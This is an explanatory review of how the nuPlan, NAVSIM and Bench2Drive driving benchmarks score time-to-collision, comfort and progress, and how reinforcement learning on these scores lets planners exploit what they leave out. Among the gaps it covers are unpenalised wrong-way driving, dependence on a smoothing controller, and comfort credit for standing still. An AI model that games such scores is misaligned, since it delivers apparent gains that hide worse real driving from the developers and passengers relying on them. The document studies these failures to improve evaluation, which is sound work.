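The TTC check is pass or fail. According to the benchmark's documentation (nuPlan, 2023), the software calculates two-dimensional TTC in steps of 0.1 seconds, looking up to 3 seconds ahead. A run passes if TTC stays above 0.95 seconds throughout. Vehicles alongside count only when the ego vehicle is changing lanes or crossing a junction, and vehicles behind never count.

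The gentle stop at the traffic light passes because its minimum TTC is 1.4 seconds. A limit this low doesn't penalise ordinary queueing, but it can also pass a run about to end in a crash. If the run ends when the ego vehicle is 20 metres from a stationary car and closing at 20 metres per second, TTC is 1.0 second. The vehicle would have had to start braking at a TTC of 1.67 seconds to avoid the crash at a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared.

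Comfort is pass or fail too. Six quantities must stay within their limits at every instant:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Forward and backward acceleration | −4.05 to 2.40 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Forward or backward jerk | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² |

nuPlan's developers took these limits from recordings of expert drivers, not from passengers. The sideways limit is about 0.5 g, which is harsher than the slalom that Irmak and colleagues used to make people carsick.

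*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) gives TTC and progress a weight of 5 each in the total score, keeping to the speed limit 4 and comfort 2. The weighted average is then multiplied by penalties for at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving into oncoming traffic and making too little progress. An emergency stop that breaks the comfort limits therefore lowers the score by 12.5 points out of 100, while an at-fault collision with a pedestrian reduces it to zero.

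Those priorities are sensible, but nuPlan doesn't penalize the ego vehicle for a collision when another vehicle hits it from behind. Software that brakes hard for a shadow and causes a rear-end crash loses points only for comfort and lost progress.

The limits may not suit other places either. *Shift & Drift* (2026) applied nuPlan's scoring to denser traffic, but first checked how the recorded human drivers would have scored. It then changed the default limits because they would have penalised reasonable driving.

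### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

In NAVSIM, the planner receives real camera images once and makes a four-second plan that it never revises. A simulated controller then steers the car along that plan while other road users replay their recorded movements. This is an open-loop test because the car's movements don't change the planner's input. In a closed-loop test, such as a nuPlan run, the planner keeps responding to the results of its own actions.

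*NAVSIM* (2024) defines the score for each scene as

$$\text{score}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. EP is the car's progress, from 0 to 1, compared with what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC and comfort (C) are each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A plan with NC and DAC of 1 and EP of 0.8 scores 92 out of 100 if it passes both checks, 75 if it fails only comfort and 50 if it fails only TTC. The weights come from a 2023 nuPlan competition, and *ReactDrive* still used them in November 2026.

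The formula also gives 58 points to a car that stays parked when it could have driven on, provided nothing is about to hit it. The car makes no progress but passes both checks. nuPlan would give it zero, because a run must cover at least a fifth of the distance the human driver covered.

Bench2Drive, which tests a planner in closed loop on 220 short routes, has no TTC score. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*). The penalty is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. *DriveDPO* (2025) lists comfort as an additional result, so a rough ride doesn't lower the driving score.

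### How the checks become training rewards

A planner usually learns first by imitating recorded human drivers. In reinforcement learning, it then tries out different plans, and the training makes the plans that earn a higher reward more likely. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, compared planners before and after such training. Two of them, ReCogDrive and NoRD, had trained on the NAVSIM score itself. Qwen-Drive's reward used weights of 6 for progress, 4 for TTC and 2 for comfort, and also rewarded staying close to the human driver's path. Plan-R1, a planner for nuPlan, had this reward:

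$$r=g\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}+2s+p}{10}$$

Here g penalises collisions and leaving the road, s is compliance with the speed limit and p is progress.

The training samples four plans at a time and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose four plans pass every check and have peak jerks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second cubed. The roughest has a progress score of 0.9 and the others 0.8, so it earns a reward of 0.99 and they earn 0.98. Training then makes rough driving more likely. Comfort affects the result only when some plans in the group pass the comfort check and others fail it. Before this training, Plan-R1 already passed that check in more than 99% of runs.

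A developer can instead subtract a penalty that grows with jerk, as some researchers do when training cars to approach traffic lights. This distinguishes a peak of 1 from a peak of 4, but the penalty can grow too large in an emergency. If the penalty is 0.01 times the square of the peak jerk, a gentle stop with a jerk of 3 loses 0.09. An emergency stop at 12.65, the rate at which the threshold driver in UN Regulation 157 builds up braking, loses 1.6. If a collision loses only the full reward of 1, the planner will learn to crash rather than brake hard. Capping the jerk penalty avoids this.

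### Limits that almost every plan meets

When Zhu and colleagues ran 24 planner configurations through NAVSIM's main test set, the comfort check failed in 410 of 291,504 evaluations (0.14%). In *NAVSIM*, a planner that keeps its present speed and heading scores 100% for comfort, slightly more than the human drivers, but only 21 points overall. One of the comfort check's six tests can never fail, because the simulator always records the car's sideways acceleration as zero.

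Most plans are also far from the limits. On average, the quantity closest to its limit reached only about a third of that limit, both for the human drivers and for two versions of a planner called DiffusionDrive. In a typical scene, jerk could double without lowering the score.

On nuPlan, Zhu and colleagues found that Plan-R1's total score and its peak forward or backward jerk both rose after reinforcement learning:

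| Result, before → after | Other vehicles replay recordings | Other vehicles react |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 85.5 → 88.9 | 81.0 → 87.7 |
| Average peak jerk (m/s³) | 0.77 → 0.90 | 0.85 → 1.05 |
| Comfort passes | 99.9% → 99.7% | 99.6% → 98.7% |
| TTC passes | 90.1% → 90.2% | 88.8% → 90.2% |

Passengers would probably not notice the rougher driving. The higher values are still about a third of the peak jerk in the gentle stop at the traffic light, and the increases are well below the 0.53 metres per second cubed that people could just notice in the 2013 experiment. With replayed traffic, the trained planner also left the road in 1.6% of runs instead of 5.8%, so on balance it probably drives better. But the comfort score barely changed even though jerk rose consistently, so a developer could not rely on it to detect a larger increase.

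TTC had half the weight in Plan-R1's reward, but neither change in the TTC pass rate was statistically significant. The total rose mainly because the planner stayed on the road, kept to the speed limit and made more progress.

### Driving the wrong way without losing points

NAVSIM's original formula leaves out driving direction. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect by shifting plans that followed the route sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing their speed. They kept 42 pairs in which the original and shifted plans had the same TTC and comfort scores, stayed on the road and caused no collision. The shifted plans travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, but the average difference in total score was 0.002 points out of 100.

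The test shows that a car can drive on the wrong side without affecting TTC or comfort, presumably when nobody is coming the other way. It doesn't show how often wrong-way driving goes unpenalized, because the researchers selected pairs with matching scores. A simple fix is to multiply the total by a score for driving direction. When Zhu and colleagues did this, the wrong-way plans lost 80 points on average.

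Training can make this omission matter. The table compares planners trained by imitation with versions also trained with reinforcement learning. Heading jitter measures how unevenly the planned path turns, summed over half-second steps, so a jagged path has a high value.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Driving direction score | Heading jitter (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive (smaller version) | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
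| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

ReCogDrive and DiffusionDrive got slightly worse direction scores, though their total scores rose. Qwen-Drive's direction score changed too little to be statistically reliable, and NoRD improved on all three measures.

### A controller that smooths the plan

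NAVSIM doesn't penalise the jagged plans because it scores the simulated car's motion, not the plan itself. Its tracking controller follows the plan only as closely as a car can, which removes much of the roughness. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but only from 0.88 to 1.20 in the simulated drives. Zhu and colleagues removed at least 70% of the heading jitter in DiffusionDrive's plans by smoothing the positions, and the average score changed by less than one point.

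Replacing the pass-or-fail comfort check with a continuous score didn't solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues tried three continuous scores on two sets of difficult scenes, and DiffusionDrive kept between 65% and 98% of its lead over the older model. All three scores still measured the motion after the controller had smoothed it.

This is not necessarily a fault, because passengers feel the car's motion, not the plan. Zhu and colleagues accept that the benchmark has not failed if a controller makes a planner work well. The danger is that the planner comes to depend on that particular controller.

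The test used 288 closed-loop scenes, each four seconds long, and the planner made a new plan every half second. In one version the car used NAVSIM's tracking controller, and in the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly along the plan. TOAD, the last planner in the table, has no extra training but searches for a higher-scoring plan as it drives.

| Planner | Score with tracking controller | Score with playback |
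|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive (smaller version) | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |
| TOAD | 84.3 → 91.6 | 76.1 → 85.4 |

The same training helped ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive under one method and badly harmed them under the other. With playback, Qwen-Drive left the road in 26 scenes before reinforcement learning and 111 after it, yet its comfort score was still 97%.

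An earlier set of playback runs shows how Qwen-Drive went wrong. In 83% of its plans, the car was meant to slow down between half a second and one second into the plan. But the planner replaced each plan after half a second, before that slowdown, and the new plan usually set a higher speed than the old one. In one scene the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds and left the road at a junction.

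The results don't predict how often Qwen-Drive would crash on a road, because no real car can follow a plan as exactly as playback does and the researchers chose these scenes because another planner had failed in them. But a real car's controller will also differ from NAVSIM's, so a developer cannot assume that a gain in the benchmark will carry over to the vehicle.

### The planners that improved

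NoRD's score rose with both ways of moving the car, and its plans became smoother. It started from a much lower score, so it had more obvious mistakes to correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may keep it from producing strange ones. TOAD's search penalises discomfort and plans that stray from the original proposals. Zhu and colleagues think both features could explain the improvement, but they have not tested either by removing it.

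NoRD's progress score rose by 9 points although its plans became slower. NAVSIM gives no credit for progress in a scene where the car causes a serious collision or leaves the road, and the share of scenes without such a failure rose from 82% to 92%. Progress within those scenes was unchanged, so the score rose because the planner had become safer, which is a better result than the score alone suggests.

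A newer version of NAVSIM corrects some of these weaknesses. It penalises wrong-way driving and running red lights, and adds scores for lane keeping and for consistency between successive plans. The consistency check compares the simulated motion from two plans at the times when they overlap, and fails if, for example, jerk typically differs by more than 0.5 metres per second cubed. Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* describes an analysis tool with the same scores.

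On the new version's official test, ReCogDrive's pass rate for consistency fell from 76% to 33% after reinforcement learning in the original scenes. Its total score no longer improved, going from 27.8 to 27.0. Qwen-Drive's gain also disappeared, but NoRD's total rose from 17.8 to 25.7. The most convincing improvement therefore remained under the broader score, while the two doubtful ones disappeared. The score still can't show whether a gain would hold with a different controller.

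### Comfort points for standing still

Bench2Drive uses nuPlan's comfort limits but applies them to each second of a route separately. The comfort score is the share of seconds in which the car stays within every limit. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found several errors in the code:

- It treats 20 readings a second as if they were 10, which doubles the calculated jerk. The gentle stop's peak of 3 metres per second cubed becomes 6 and fails.
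- It compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, an error by a factor of 57. At 10 metres per second, a car fails in any bend with a radius below about 600 metres.
- What it calls yaw acceleration is only a smoothed yaw rate.
- It smooths over too few readings, which leaves more noise in the jerk, and it handles each second in isolation, which creates false jumps at the edges.

With these errors, a moving car almost always fails and a stationary one always passes. But correcting the code isn't enough, because every second a car spends stopped still counts as comfortable. A car that fails the comfort test for all 20 seconds of its driving, then gets stuck for 60, scores 75%. A car that completes the route in 80 seconds and drives comfortably for half that time scores 50%.

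Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran eight driving models on all 220 routes. The original comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time a model spent stationary. Correcting the code and smoothing the whole drive at once reduced the correlation to 0.66. They then divided each route into 100 stretches of equal length and scored the share of stretches that were comfortable. Waiting adds no distance, so it no longer raises the score, and the correlation fell to 0.06.

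| Model | Time stationary | Original comfort score | Code corrected | Scored by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 48% | 46 | 57 | 37 |
| UniAD | 46% | 39 | 79 | 73 |
| SimLingo | 32% | 32 | 37 | 26 |
| Orion | 23% | 15 | 70 | 76 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7% | 8 | 24 | 50 |

VAD had the highest original comfort score of the eight models, largely because it spent almost half its time standing still. SparseDriveV2 had the lowest, but it scored higher than VAD when the score covered only distance driven.

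The original correlation is convincing even with only eight models, because its true value plausibly lies between about 0.84 and 0.99. The final correlation is much less certain, and its true value could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7. The better reason to trust the repair is that a distance-based score cannot reward waiting.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the new score matches what passengers feel. They checked only whether faster models tended to have lower comfort scores, and the correlation (−0.69) fell just short of statistical significance. The new score also still uses nuPlan's 1.5-second window to calculate jerk, which is long enough to hide the lurch at the end of the abrupt stop at the traffic light.

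The error had also created an apparent conflict between comfort and good driving. Under the original score, models with higher driving scores were significantly less comfortable. Under the new score, there was no significant relationship after adjusting for speed. CaRL, the only one of the eight models trained by reinforcement learning, was the most comfortable for its speed, although its reward contained no comfort term. This is only one model, but a planner can evidently learn to drive smoothly by this measure without a jerk penalty.

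### Whether a fixed plan predicts closed-loop driving

Closed-loop tests can take hours per model, so developers would like to rely on open-loop scores. But an older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, had no significant correlation with the closed-loop Bench2Drive driving score among seven models that Wang and colleagues examined.

NAVSIM's developers compared its score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 151 planners and found that it matched more closely than the older kind of measure did. Some of this agreement is built in, because both scores combine collisions, road keeping, progress, TTC and comfort in similar ways.

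Bench2Drive provides a more independent comparison. Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight models that researchers had tested on both benchmarks. The table gives the correlation between the models' rankings on each NAVSIM measure and their rankings by driving score:

| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Total score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road | 0.71 |
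| TTC | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.45 |

Comfort isn't in the table because every model scored at least 99.9%. When Wang and colleagues left TTC and comfort out of the total, its correlation was still 0.90. The models' TTC scores differed little, ranging from 92.9 to 97.2, so the researchers don't conclude that TTC is uninformative. With eight models, a correlation of 0.59 could also be due to chance.

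One model, SafeDrive, accounts for much of TTC's poor result. It had the best TTC and collision scores but only the fifth-best driving score. Without it, TTC's correlation would be 0.79. Wang and colleagues argue that SafeDrive drives too cautiously and loses points for going too slowly. This is doubtful, because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately from the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than two of the models with higher driving scores.

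Closed-loop scores also have errors. Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes replaces a model's steering with its own. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues prevented this on ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53 to 20, while VAD's hardly changed. A program that drove at a constant speed towards the next point on the route scored 49. UniAD was already last among Wang and colleagues' eight models, so correcting its score would not change the rankings. But repeated runs of the same model can differ by about 5 points, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

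Training a model to raise its open-loop score can make its closed-loop driving worse, even if the two scores are highly correlated across different models. In Zhu and colleagues' earlier playback tests, reinforcement learning raised the open-loop scores of Qwen-Drive and two versions of ReCogDrive by 5 to 9 points but lowered their closed-loop scores on the same scenes by 21 to 38 points. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which open-loop results did predict closed-loop failures within one family of models, but those models improved through more data and computing power. A planner optimised for the open-loop score can instead exploit whatever the score leaves out. A developer who trains on NAVSIM's score therefore needs to check the result in closed-loop runs, using the controller that the car will have.
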